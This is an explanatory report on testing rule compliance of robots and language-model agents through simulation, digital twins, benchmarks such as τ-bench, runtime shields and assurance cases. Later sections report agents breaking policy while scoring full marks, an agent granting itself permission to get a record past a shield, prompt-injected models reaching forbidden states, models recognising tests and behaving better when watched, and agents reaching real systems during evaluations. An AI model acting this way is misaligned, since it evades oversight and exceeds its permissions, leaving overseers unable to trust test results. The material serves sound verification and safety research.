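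The 95 percent is an average over all the samples that the tester might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can give too small a tolerance. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use a stricter statement. If the tester takes the largest of *N* measured gaps as the tolerance, then the probability that a new gap exceeds it is at most *q*, with confidence

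1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

For 60 pairs and 95 percent confidence, *q* is 4.9 percent. This is the same arithmetic as the bound for runs without a violation.

Akella and colleagues measured how much a simple model of a vehicle that drives and turns differed from two real platforms, a four-legged robot and the Robotarium robot testbed at Georgia Tech. They added random disturbances as large as that difference to the model, then tested their controllers on it. The controllers then steered the real robots around obstacles without further tuning.

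Their gap covers only one step of the model, which is a tenth of a second for the four-legged robot, so a four-minute run has 2,400 steps. To keep the chance of an excessive gap during the run below 5 percent, the makers would have to keep it below about 0.002 percent per step. Confirming that takes about 144,000 steps without an excessive gap. That is 60 four-minute runs, so measuring single steps saves no robot time. The steps would also have to be independent, which successive steps in one run rarely are.

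Random disturbances can also hide a steady error. Random errors of up to one centimetre to the left or right typically add up to about 6 centimetres over 100 steps. A worn wheel that pulls one centimetre to the left at every step causes a drift of one metre over the same distance, unless the controller corrects it.

The gap also depends on where the robot is. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports different gaps for different environments. The method in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) lets the gap vary with the robot's state and commands, so the tolerance could be tight on a bare floor and wide on a thick rug. However, the method measures the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so its guarantee extends to the real robot only if the simulator closely resembles reality.

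All these estimates assume that the measured runs come from the same mix of situations as later ones. When the mix is unknown, Qin and colleagues propose bounding the gap for the worst possible input by testing a grid of inputs. Their proof establishes the failure probability for each input separately. A claim about every input at once would require a further step, such as adding up the failure probabilities across the grid.

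They also prove a result about how serious the failures are. Suppose the worst 5 percent of simulated falls leave 40 seconds to spare on average, and the largest 5 percent of gaps average 55 seconds. Then ALMI is at most 15 seconds late on average in the worst 5 percent of real falls. A single kind of fall that the camera never detects makes the average gap infinite. The estimation method requires a cap on the gap, so in that case the result would depend on the cap the makers chose.

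### A combined bound for ALMI

Suppose the makers simulate 3,000 falls, and ALMI calls with at least 30 seconds to spare in all of them. They also stage 60 falls with the real robot, simulate each one in the twin, and find that the two delays never differ by more than 30 seconds. The bounds are:

| Evidence | What the bound limits | Upper bound | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 simulated falls | Simulated calls with less than 30 seconds to spare | 0.1% | 95% |
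| 60 paired falls | Gaps of more than 30 seconds | 4.9% | 95% |
| Both together | Late calls by the real robot | about 5% | 90% |
| 60 staged falls without a twin, all with calls on time | Late calls by the real robot | 4.9% | 95% |

The joint confidence is lower because either bound could be wrong. To reach 95 percent joint confidence, the makers would need 97.5 percent confidence in each bound, which would raise the combined bound to about 6.1 percent.

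Using the twin therefore makes the result slightly worse. Simulating a million falls would hardly help, because the 4.9 percent comes from the physical trials. The makers could also learn whether ALMI called in time by timing those trials with a stopwatch, without comparing them with the twin.

A twin improves the bound only if the makers can measure the gap more easily or safely than they can measure compliance directly. They can for ALMI's driving. If the robot makes 20 trips a day between the rooms, the makers can compare 3,000 ordinary trips with the twin in 150 days, without staging any falls. If every trip is within the tolerance, the bound's two terms add up to about 0.2 percent. Confirming a rate that low directly would take about 1,500 staged falls.

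But those trips cover only the driving. Recognising the user and getting an answer need their own tolerances and trials, and each adds a term to the sum. The part with the fewest trials largely determines the total bound, so if the makers can test recognition on only 60 people lying on the floor, it goes back to about 5 percent.

Measurements of the gap can also remain useful after a software update. Direct evidence of compliance applies to the version the makers tested, but the wheels may slip on the rug as much as before. Qin and colleagues recommend their method for this purpose because a few new paired runs can replace a long series of simulations. This shortcut doesn't work if the new version drives faster or takes routes where nobody has measured the gap.

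Safety is the other reason to measure the gap separately. The makers shouldn't start a fire to test R2, but they can safely measure how long the alarm signal takes to reach the robot and how long a call takes to connect. For assent, measuring the gap is no easier than measuring compliance, because both require answers from people who have really fallen.

### The handover study

*A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2019) contains the fullest comparison of simulated and real results for a robot working with people. BERT 2, a humanoid robot with only an upper body, had the simple task of handing objects to people at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It picks up the object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on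 it and is pulling gently.

The team examined the handover task by model checking, simulation and physical trials. They call the method corroborative because they use each technique to check the others. When two disagree, they look for the mistake and correct it. Their target success rate was 95 percent for a factory or 60 percent for a research laboratory. Ten volunteers, eight of whom had experience with robotics, each completed ten handovers after a practice session.

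| Technique | First success rate | Main faults the team corrected | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | almost 100% | The model left out dropped objects and software errors, and misused the sensors' failure rates | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (80 of 100) | The robot dropped too many objects, and the simulated sensors and person were too reliable | 87.8% (439 of 500) |
| Physical trials | 88% (88 of 100) | None | 88.0% |

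In the first simulations, BERT 2 dropped the object in about 20 percent of runs, a failure the formal model didn't include. In a separate test, the real hand dropped the object in three of 100 attempts. In the trials with volunteers, the robot dropped two objects, failed to notice seven people pulling, and lost track of the object's position three times.

The team gave the simulated object and joints more realistic physical properties and made the simulated tracking system fail occasionally. They also let the simulated person pull more gently, lowering the minimum force from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until failures were about as frequent as in the trials.

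Even with the measured sensor failure rates, the formal model still predicted almost 100 percent success. The team had measured failures per handover, but the model applied those rates to each reading. Because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for 100 seconds, a failed reading rarely mattered. When the team allowed each sensor only one result per handover, the predicted success rate fell to 90.0 percent. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2 percent, and adding a rare software error lowered it to 88.0 percent.

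#### What the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues conclude that the robot meets the laboratory target but not the factory one, and that the agreement makes this conclusion more certain. However, they had fitted both the simulator and the formal model to the same 100 trials. The model's final figure is essentially the product of four measured success rates, for the software, the grip, the pressure sensor and the location sensor:

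0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 0.880.

It isn't surprising that the results agree. The three figures lie within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but 88 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80 to 94 percent, even if we treat the trials as independent. The team calibrated the simulator but didn't validate the corrected version on new trials.

The disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because they revealed a missing kind of failure and a misused probability. More runs of the same model would not have exposed either problem. The larger set of simulations also revealed the software error, in which the robot's motion planner failed to respond in time, once in 500 runs. If the error is equally common in the real robot, 100 physical trials would have about an 82 percent chance of missing it.

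#### A perfect score for the wrong condition

The team also checked the requirement that BERT 2 hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot did so in all 446 simulation runs in which the monitor classified the person as ready. In the physical trials, it failed to do so in 10 of 98.

The simulator's monitor counted the person as ready only when the robot's sensors reported her as ready. When a sensor missed her pull, the monitor recorded her as not ready, so the requirement didn't apply. In the physical trials, people judged readiness by watching what the volunteer did. Webster and colleagues recognised this problem and noted that the simulated result covers only the robot's high-level decisions.

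From 446 runs without a violation, one could calculate with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.7 percent. The physical rate was 10 percent, about 15 times that limit. ALMI's makers would underestimate its violation rate in the same way if they checked R3' only against the falls that the robot detects.

Another requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand when it was within ten centimetres of the person. The simulated person never came that close in 500 runs, so the simulation didn't test the requirement. Real volunteers did come that close, and BERT 2 complied in all 90 trials that could be checked. The twin's makers would have needed to correct the simulated person's movements before they could use the simulation to test this requirement.

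#### Trying to prove the simulator wrong

Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) propose the same method for self-driving cars in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (V&V stands for verification and validation). They want to combine proofs about traffic rules with simulated drives, and they leave physical tests for later work. They point out that "corroborate" can mean only that two results are consistent. In a stronger sense, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, a result is corroborated only if somebody has seriously tried to refute it and failed.

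The handover study meets the weaker standard. To meet the stronger one, the team could have stopped adjusting the corrected simulator, used it to predict how often BERT 2 would succeed with a heavier object or with people new to robots, and then run those trials. ALMI's makers could do the same with an errand the robot has never run, writing down the predicted delay and the largest error they would accept before sending the real robot through the flat.

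## Testing language-model agents in simulated workplaces

An airline can let a language model answer its customers and change their bookings. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to software tools, such as one that cancels a reservation. The agent's workplace consists of databases and programs, so engineers can copy it almost exactly. They still have to imitate the customers and the outside world, but they don't have to simulate physical problems such as a robot's wheels slipping on a rug or its camera missing part of the floor.

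In other ways such an agent is harder to verify than ALMI. FDR could check ALMI's design because a RoboChart model defines which state follows from which event. Tuan and Sanyal point out that model checking assumes such well-defined transitions, and that language-model agents lack them. The agent receives its rules as a document in ordinary English, and nothing in its construction guarantees that it will follow them. The main evidence before deployment therefore comes from simulation and is only statistical.

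A language-model agent can act differently in the same situation, because the model usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones. Companies also replace the model often. Kekatos and colleagues note that armed forces receive models as finished components, which the vendor updates on its own schedule. A test result applies to the version tested, so Tuan and Sanyal tie their proposed certificate to one version of an agent.

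Most simulated workplaces are ordinary simulations because they don't represent a particular company. A company could turn one into a digital twin by loading in its own tools and policy, and regularly copying in its records.

### How τ-bench works

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published the workplace that most later ones follow. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated an online shop and an airline. Each has five parts:

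- *A database.* The shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
- *Tools.* The shop's agent has 15, and seven of them change the database.
- *A policy.* This document tells the agent what it may do, for example that it can exchange only orders that have arrived.
- *A simulated customer.* A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.
- *A check.* When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one and looks for required information in the agent's messages.

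The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the agent has to work out from the airline's policy how many bags a passenger must pay for, and the booking tool doesn't check that number. Only the rules that the tools don't enforce test whether the agent follows the policy.

In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one of these for the same order. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, and to ask for both amounts. The correct result is a return of the bottle, which saves $54.04, and the agent must also mention the $41.64 that the exchange would have saved. The score is

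r = r(database) × r(information),

where each factor is 0 or 1. The instructions must leave only one correct outcome, or the program couldn't grade the run by comparing databases. Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times, partly to find ambiguous instructions.

#### Repeated trials

Because the agent's behaviour varies, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* independent trials, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

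C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials, pass^1 is 75 percent and pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21 percent.

Pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k trials, can separate agents with the same average. If one agent always completes 60 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 60 percent chance on every task, both have a pass^1 of 60 percent. But the first has a pass^8 of 60 percent, and the second has a pass^8 of only 1.7 percent. GPT-4o, the best model tested in 2024, completed 61 percent of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. For a company that receives the same request thousands of times, pass^8 is more informative than the average. However, repeated trials vary only the conversation, so running 115 tasks eight times each still covers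 only 115 situations.

Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions. Its success rate in the simulated shop fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, so it was apparently completing most of those tasks by common sense. At the simulated airline, where the rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. A good score in the shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows a written policy. Other testers could easily run the same check. If an agent complies with a rule just as often without being told it, the test can't show that the agent obeys instructions it would not have guessed.

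### A correct result from a broken rule

The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. Here are two invented runs of Mei's task:

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the order | The agent looks up the order |
| 2 | It gives Mei both amounts and asks whether to return the bottle | It returns the bottle |
| 3 | Mei confirms | It gives Mei both amounts |
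| 4 | It returns the bottle | Mei thanks it |
| Final database | Return requested | Return requested |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

The second agent broke the rule, and the check can't detect this because both runs end in the same state. Mei happened to want the return, but a customer who preferred the cheaper chair could no longer have exchanged anything in that order. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give a return without confirmation as their example.

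A monitor that reads the whole trace can catch the violation with a rule such as

always(return → the customer has already confirmed).

It then needs a trace mapping for "confirmed". This mapping is easier to define than the one for *humanAssents*, because the record contains every word exactly as the agent received it, though some answers are still borderline.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a similar case from the airline. A customer with seven reservations asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received full marks. The paper's checking tool, which uses language models to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check the trace against them, found several faults. The agent had written to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids. It had also remarked that her itinerary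 now made more sense, although it was not supposed to give opinions, and it hadn't checked that the cancellations had gone through. The last fault shows a difficulty with such checking tools, which can count a departure from their own model's predictions as a fault. Here, the model had predicted that a sensible plan would include the check.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how common hidden faults are. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, and had GPT-5 judge the full transcripts. It judged whether the agent

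- acted within the policy
- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered her questions.

Depending on the model and the workplace, 27–78 percent of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes failed on at least one of these points. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without such a fault, the range of pass^4 scores fell from 18–58 percent to 2–24 percent.

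These figures are not rates of broken rules, because an unanswered question counts as much as a forbidden refund. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, though Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand. Even if GPT-5 was wrong about many of the faults, a final-state check clearly misses a lot.

Some faults can be detected without a model as judge. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a workplace in which a program checks, before each action, that the participant proposing it owns the tool. The paper measures where a run went wrong directly from the event log. Other violations may never occur in a fixed set of tasks. *PROBE* (2026) notes that some rules can come into play in almost every message, while others require a rare database state or a change that the agent attempts after an incomplete confirmation. It proposes training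 a second model to steer conversations towards these rarer situations, much as LawBreaker searches for dangerous traffic.

### Scores in 2026

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, in which the customer can act as well as talk, and τ³-bench in March 2026. The latter adds a bank with 698 internal documents, which the agent has to search for the relevant rules. An average task needs information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten uses of a tool. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80 percent in the older workplaces. The bank is much harder:

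| Model | One trial | All four trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, best in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, best in Sierra's later tests | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3 percent, in newer, independent runs. The set-ups may differ from Sierra's, so better models may not explain all of the increase over Sierra's figures.

The tasks are difficult mostly because the documents are hard to understand. Even when Sierra gave the best model of March exactly the documents it needed, the model completed only about 40 percent of the tasks. One common error concerns norms directly. Many models do what the customer asked and then add something she didn't ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. The final-state check works well here because the extra action changes the database.

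According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton HAL, a university project that compares agents, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. An agent can fail such a task by following the rules. Sierra corrected many tasks for τ³-bench after outside audits, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

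### Language models as customers

Simulated customers are cheap. In 2024, one conversation in the shop cost 38 cents for the agent and 23 cents for the simulated customer, so 3,000 conversations would have cost less than $2,000. ALMI's makers could not have staged 3,000 falls for that amount. But the validity of the result depends on whether real customers would have behaved in the same way.

There are reasons to doubt that simulated customers behave like real ones. Mei's instructions specify what she wants in every case, while real customers often make up their minds during the conversation. In one of Yao and colleagues' runs, the simulated customer accepted a lamp that the agent recommended without checking that it had the features she had asked for. They argue that real people make such mistakes too, and that agents should cope with them. That is a fair way to test the agent, but it doesn't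 show how often real people make these mistakes. Cao and colleagues also found the opposite effect, in which quirks of the simulated customer let an agent succeed by accident.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, cite research in which simulated users differed systematically from real people, enough that it could change conclusions about how good an assistant was. They distinguish four ways to fill a human role in a test: a real person, a replay of what a person once did, a program with fixed rules, and a language model. A replay is the most faithful until the agent does something new, because the recording doesn't contain the person's response. They want studies whose conclusions rely on a language model in the human role either to compare the model with real people or to show how the results change with a different simulated user. They have not tested the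 proposal experimentally.

For a rule about confirmation, the main danger is a simulated customer who is too agreeable. If she always says yes, testers never see what the agent does after a no. Testers could run every task with three simulated customers: one who agrees, one who refuses and one who changes her mind after agreeing. This would find faults, but estimating a violation rate would also require records of how often real customers do each.

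Voice agents face some of the same problems as ALMI. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* simulates callers with accents, background noise and bad connections, who often interrupt. An agent may miss a customer's "yes" to a cancellation and keep asking. Voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks with clean sound and 26 to 38 percent under realistic conditions, while text agents that reason before answering completed about 85 percent. Rules that an agent follows reliably in text therefore need to be tested separately by telephone.

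### The evacuation study

Kekatos and colleagues wanted to prevent violations as well as count them. Their evacuation agent chooses landing zones, requests clearances and shares medical records with allied hospitals. A program they call a shield intercepts each action before it reaches the agent's tools, tries it on a copy of the simulated world, and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

#### Three parts of a rule

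They split each written clause into up to three parts, and a separate monitor checks each one.

The *spatial* part concerns where things are and where they can go. The monitor uses one map for both terrain and computer networks, since whether a threat can reach a landing zone and whether a record can reach a foreign computer are the same kind of question. For example, a rule might require a landing zone to be at least 4 kilometres from any threat. A zone 3 kilometres away across open ground breaks this rule, but one 2.5 kilometres away is acceptable if the only path to it runs through terrain that gives cover. On a network, opening a data channel is a violation as soon as it puts a protected record within reach of a forbidden computer, even if nobody has sent the record.

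The *temporal* part concerns order and deadlines. An aircraft may launch only with a recent clearance and a launch authority, and it must launch within an hour of the report if a casualty is urgent. Permission to share one casualty's record doesn't cover another's.

The *textual* part concerns what a document contains. The monitor looks for an official marking or, failing that, for suspicious words.

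All three monitors read the same stream of events. Each event records the time, the actor, the kind of event, the tool, its arguments and any labels. If one action has several effects, they all get the same timestamp. Otherwise each effect would seem to happen slightly later than the last, and the time limits would gradually drift without any warning.

Each monitor returns one of the four verdicts described earlier, and the worst one decides:

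satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated.

Some conditions only determine when a rule applies. In the case of the misused medical marking, crossing the front line is lawful in itself, so the spatial monitor reports only that the aircraft has crossed. The rule about its cargo then applies. The shield also records which monitors contributed to a refusal, so an operator can see the reason.

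#### Results

The team wrote nine attacks, sequences of actions that end in a violation, and nine harmless missions.

| What checked the actions | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless missions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one monitor | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Temporal and textual | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Spatial and textual | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
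| All three, refusing definite violations | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A filter that judges each action on its own | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The last row supports the main argument. The filter has no memory, so it can't check whether somebody has already authorised a transfer. It therefore lets through attacks made of innocent-looking steps and blocks legitimate work.

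Nine attacks are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers designed them against rules they had written themselves. They added 400 randomly varied scenarios, in which the shield missed no attack and refused no harmless mission. This puts the rate of missed attacks below about 2 percent for scenarios of that kind. A second set, about military supplies, gave the same results, but they made it by copying the first and changing the names, so it shows only that the method is easy to transfer. The random scenarios also exposed a bug that the handwritten ones had not revealed. The shield had looked up a permission under two different names, so it had refused all 33 harmless missions that opened a permitted channel.

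A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then chose the actions. When an attacker's instruction was hidden in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 missions without the shield and in none of 12 with it. With so few missions, the true rate with the shield could be as high as 24 percent. The shield also refused an average of 4.6 actions per mission when there was no attack, so it interfered with ordinary work.

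A larger experiment used a simple planning program that didn't know the rules. Across 400 missions, it broke them in 77 percent of missions without the shield and in none with it. The shield also reduced the share of missions that delivered the casualty's record from 100 to 85 percent. After a refusal, the planner found a permitted alternative in 248 of 308 missions. It abandoned the other 60, correctly under the rules, because no permitted hospital was within reach.

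#### Where assurance failed

The team also looked for ways around the shield and found two serious ones. The tools that created records, copied them and wrote summaries could all place a record without passing the spatial check, so an agent could copy a record straight to a forbidden computer. An agent could also open the channel while no protected record existed and create the record afterwards, which a live agent discovered by accident, without help.

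The other fault was that the agent could grant permissions. The rule required permission before a record left the medical network, so the agent gave itself permission and sent the record. The event stream recorded who took each action, but the monitor did not use this information. The team corrected both faults and repeated all the experiments.

They found these faults only after finishing the rest of the evaluation. The rules were correct, and their temporal monitor gave the same results as MonPoly, an established monitoring program, at every point. But neither fact shows that every route to a forbidden result goes through a check. Their remedy for the first fault is a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place with every tool that can place one, and requires a refusal each time. A company with a return rule could do the same for every tool that can issue a refund.

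The shield checks actions whatever model proposes them, so much of the evidence about it remains valid even when vendors replace the model every few months. The exception is evidence about the textual monitor, because its fixed list of words can't recognise a new model's paraphrases.

### Agents that recognise a test

Test results may not carry over to the real workplace, even if a bank copies that workplace perfectly and has excellent simulated customers, because a language model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. For example, a simulated shop with 50 products and 500 customers is unusually small, and published tasks may have been in the model's training data.

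*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Both did better with agents that use tools than with ordinary chat. Newer models may well be better at this.

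There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Anti-scheming training reduced their frequency in OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and the team found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

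An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an agent breaks the confirmation rule in 0.1 percent of the conversations it takes for tests and in 5 percent of the others. If it recognises 90 percent of the simulated conversations, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

If the agent never mistakes a real customer for a test, its violation rate in deployment is 5 percent, more than eight times the rate in testing. The theorems for carrying results from a twin to reality don't help, because the agent behaves differently in deployment even when its surroundings are identical, whereas ALMI's wheels slip on the rug whether or not the robot is being tested.

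To check whether an agent behaves better when it believes it is being tested, testers can run the same task in two versions, one unchanged and one with an obvious sign that it is a test. If the agent breaks the rule less often in the second version, its good behaviour depends partly on that belief. If the rates are equal, the agent may be indifferent to tests, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. Its written reasoning doesn't establish which explanation is right, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

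The alternative is to make the test harder to recognise. Realistic names, untidy records and rambling customers all remove clues, though nobody can be sure that none remain. Another option is shadow mode, in which an agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that checked new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Invented customers whose names had no accents would not have revealed this fault. But shadow mode tests an agent's first decision much better than it tests a long conversation, because customers don't react to decisions that have no effect.

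Connecting a test agent to real services would remove further clues, but it is dangerous. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached the systems of real organisations during evaluations believed to be isolated.

Guardrails are less affected by this problem. A program that blocks a return until the customer confirms it makes the same check whatever the agent believes about the customer. Its weak points are the tools it doesn't cover, and an agent that behaves well during tests may first try those tools only after deployment.

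## Judging the evidence and keeping it valid after deployment

An outside assessor, perhaps from a regulator, an insurer or a care provider, may have to decide whether ALMI can move into a user's flat. The assessor will probably not watch the simulated falls, and must judge from a report whether the results support the makers' conclusion. That is hard if the report only lists tests, because the assessor must work out which result supports which part of the conclusion, and what is missing.

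### An assurance case for R3'

An assurance case, like the one for Project Bluebird's airspace twin, contains claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence is sufficient. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a case as a tree with the main claim at the top. The notation also has boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. In one example, the claim that a control system is acceptably safe depends on the assumption that the engineers have identified all hazards. Nobody can prove this, but an assessor can dispute the assumption because the case states it explicitly.

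A case also needs challenges, questions that could show a claim doesn't follow from its evidence. The notation's six main elements don't include them, so the assessor should expect to supply some.

The main claim has to be specific enough to test. "ALMI respects the user's autonomy" is too vague. Using the 3,000 simulated falls and 60 staged ones from the combined bound above, the makers could claim that the current version of ALMI, in this user's flat, calls too late after at most about 5 percent of falls, with 90 percent confidence. The sub-claims then follow the chain from the norm to the real robot:

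| Link | Sub-claim | Evidence | Question that could expose a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | The makers have identified the norms that matter after a fall | Interviews with the user and her carers, and written reasons from ethicists and lawyers | Did anybody ask the user herself? |
| Rule | R3' expresses those norms well enough | Consistency checks, and the stakeholders' decisions on difficult cases | What must ALMI do if she refuses help and then loses consciousness? |
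| Trace mapping | The events and measures in the trace match what happened in the run | Carers' timings of 200 replayed falls, and listeners' judgements of recorded answers | What value does *humanAssents* have before she answers? |
| Verdict on one run | The monitor applies R3' correctly | Tests on traces for which people have agreed the verdict | What does it return for an unconscious user and no call? |
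| Many runs | ALMI rarely has less than 30 seconds to spare in the twin | 3,000 falls from a documented scenario distribution | Did the makers change the software after seeing these runs? |
| Real system | The real delay rarely differs from the simulated one by more than 30 seconds | 60 falls, each staged in the flat and simulated in the twin | Who acted out the falls, and do they answer ALMI as the user would? |

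R3' already fails two of these challenges. It can let ALMI leave the user on the floor if she refuses help and then loses consciousness, and it uses *humanAssents* before she can answer. An assessor should return the case for these reasons, no matter how many falls the makers have simulated. The main claim also covers only the duty to call, so the one-minute prohibition needs its own branch, with runs in which the user refuses.

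Even if every sub-claim is true, together they may not prove the main claim. Suppose that the trace mapping can misjudge the delay from fall to call by up to 10 seconds, that ALMI has at least 30 seconds to spare in the twin, and that the real delay never differs from the simulated one by more than 30 seconds. If the makers timed the staged falls with a stopwatch, the 30-second difference already includes the mapping's error, and the real call is on time. But if they used the mapping to measure both the real and simulated delays, its error may cancel out of the comparison, and the real call could be up to 10 seconds late. They would then need 40 seconds to spare in the twin. An assessor who checked each row of the table separately would miss this.

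Yan and colleagues automate the parts of a case that formal tools can support. Engineers write a requirement in structured English. Software then translates it into a formula, sends it to a suitable tool such as FDR, and adds the result to the case as evidence. Their case studies include a mail-delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. For ALMI, the method could provide evidence that the software design obeys R3', but not that the user will answer within a minute.

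### What regulators accept

Automated driving has the most developed rules on simulated evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that operate in a predefined area. Manufacturers can use results from virtual toolchains, which are simulators and the software around them. Their application must include:

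- how they selected ordinary, critical and failure scenarios
- the methods and tools they used, with a summary of the credibility assessment
- the results, their uncertainty and their interpretation
- a simulation handbook.

The vehicle must also comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. An assessor must therefore judge the criteria as well as the results.

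For automated valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for these systems, to prepare for their approval in unlimited numbers. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. In one of the new tests, another vehicle with right of way passes just as the parked car would pull out, and the car has to wait. The car can't pass just because the right-of-way rule never applied, since the test creates the situation in which it applies.

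The United Nations adopted global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring and reporting the vehicles' performance after deployment.

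The rules are not yet in general use. An AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, quotes a UN official who expects them to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM reported that they would do so in about a month. Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use, doesn't provide for mutual acceptance.

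The UN rules leave much to the assessor's judgement. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (an assurance case about safety) and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, which would help an assessor spot a simulator used for the wrong purpose. Another GlobalAutoRegs page describes a traffic-rule compliance study that developed 398 evaluation criteria and combined simulation with tests on closed and public roads.

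#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of system. Calinescu and colleagues treat it as binding on ALMI because the robot is intended for use in the European Union. The Act's main testing duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, so ALMI's makers would first have to determine whether their robot is one.

Article 9 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. They must define the metrics and probabilistic thresholds beforehand, and these must suit the system's purpose. A threshold for late calls would fit this description. But Article 9 doesn't mention digital twins or set a standard for a simulator's credibility.

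Article 60 allows providers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they reach the market. The requirements include an approved test plan, participants' informed consent, protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial can normally last at most six months. If the user falls on one evening in 200, a six-month trial would include about one fall, so the trial would be much more useful for recording how she answers ALMI's everyday questions than for studying falls.

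The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

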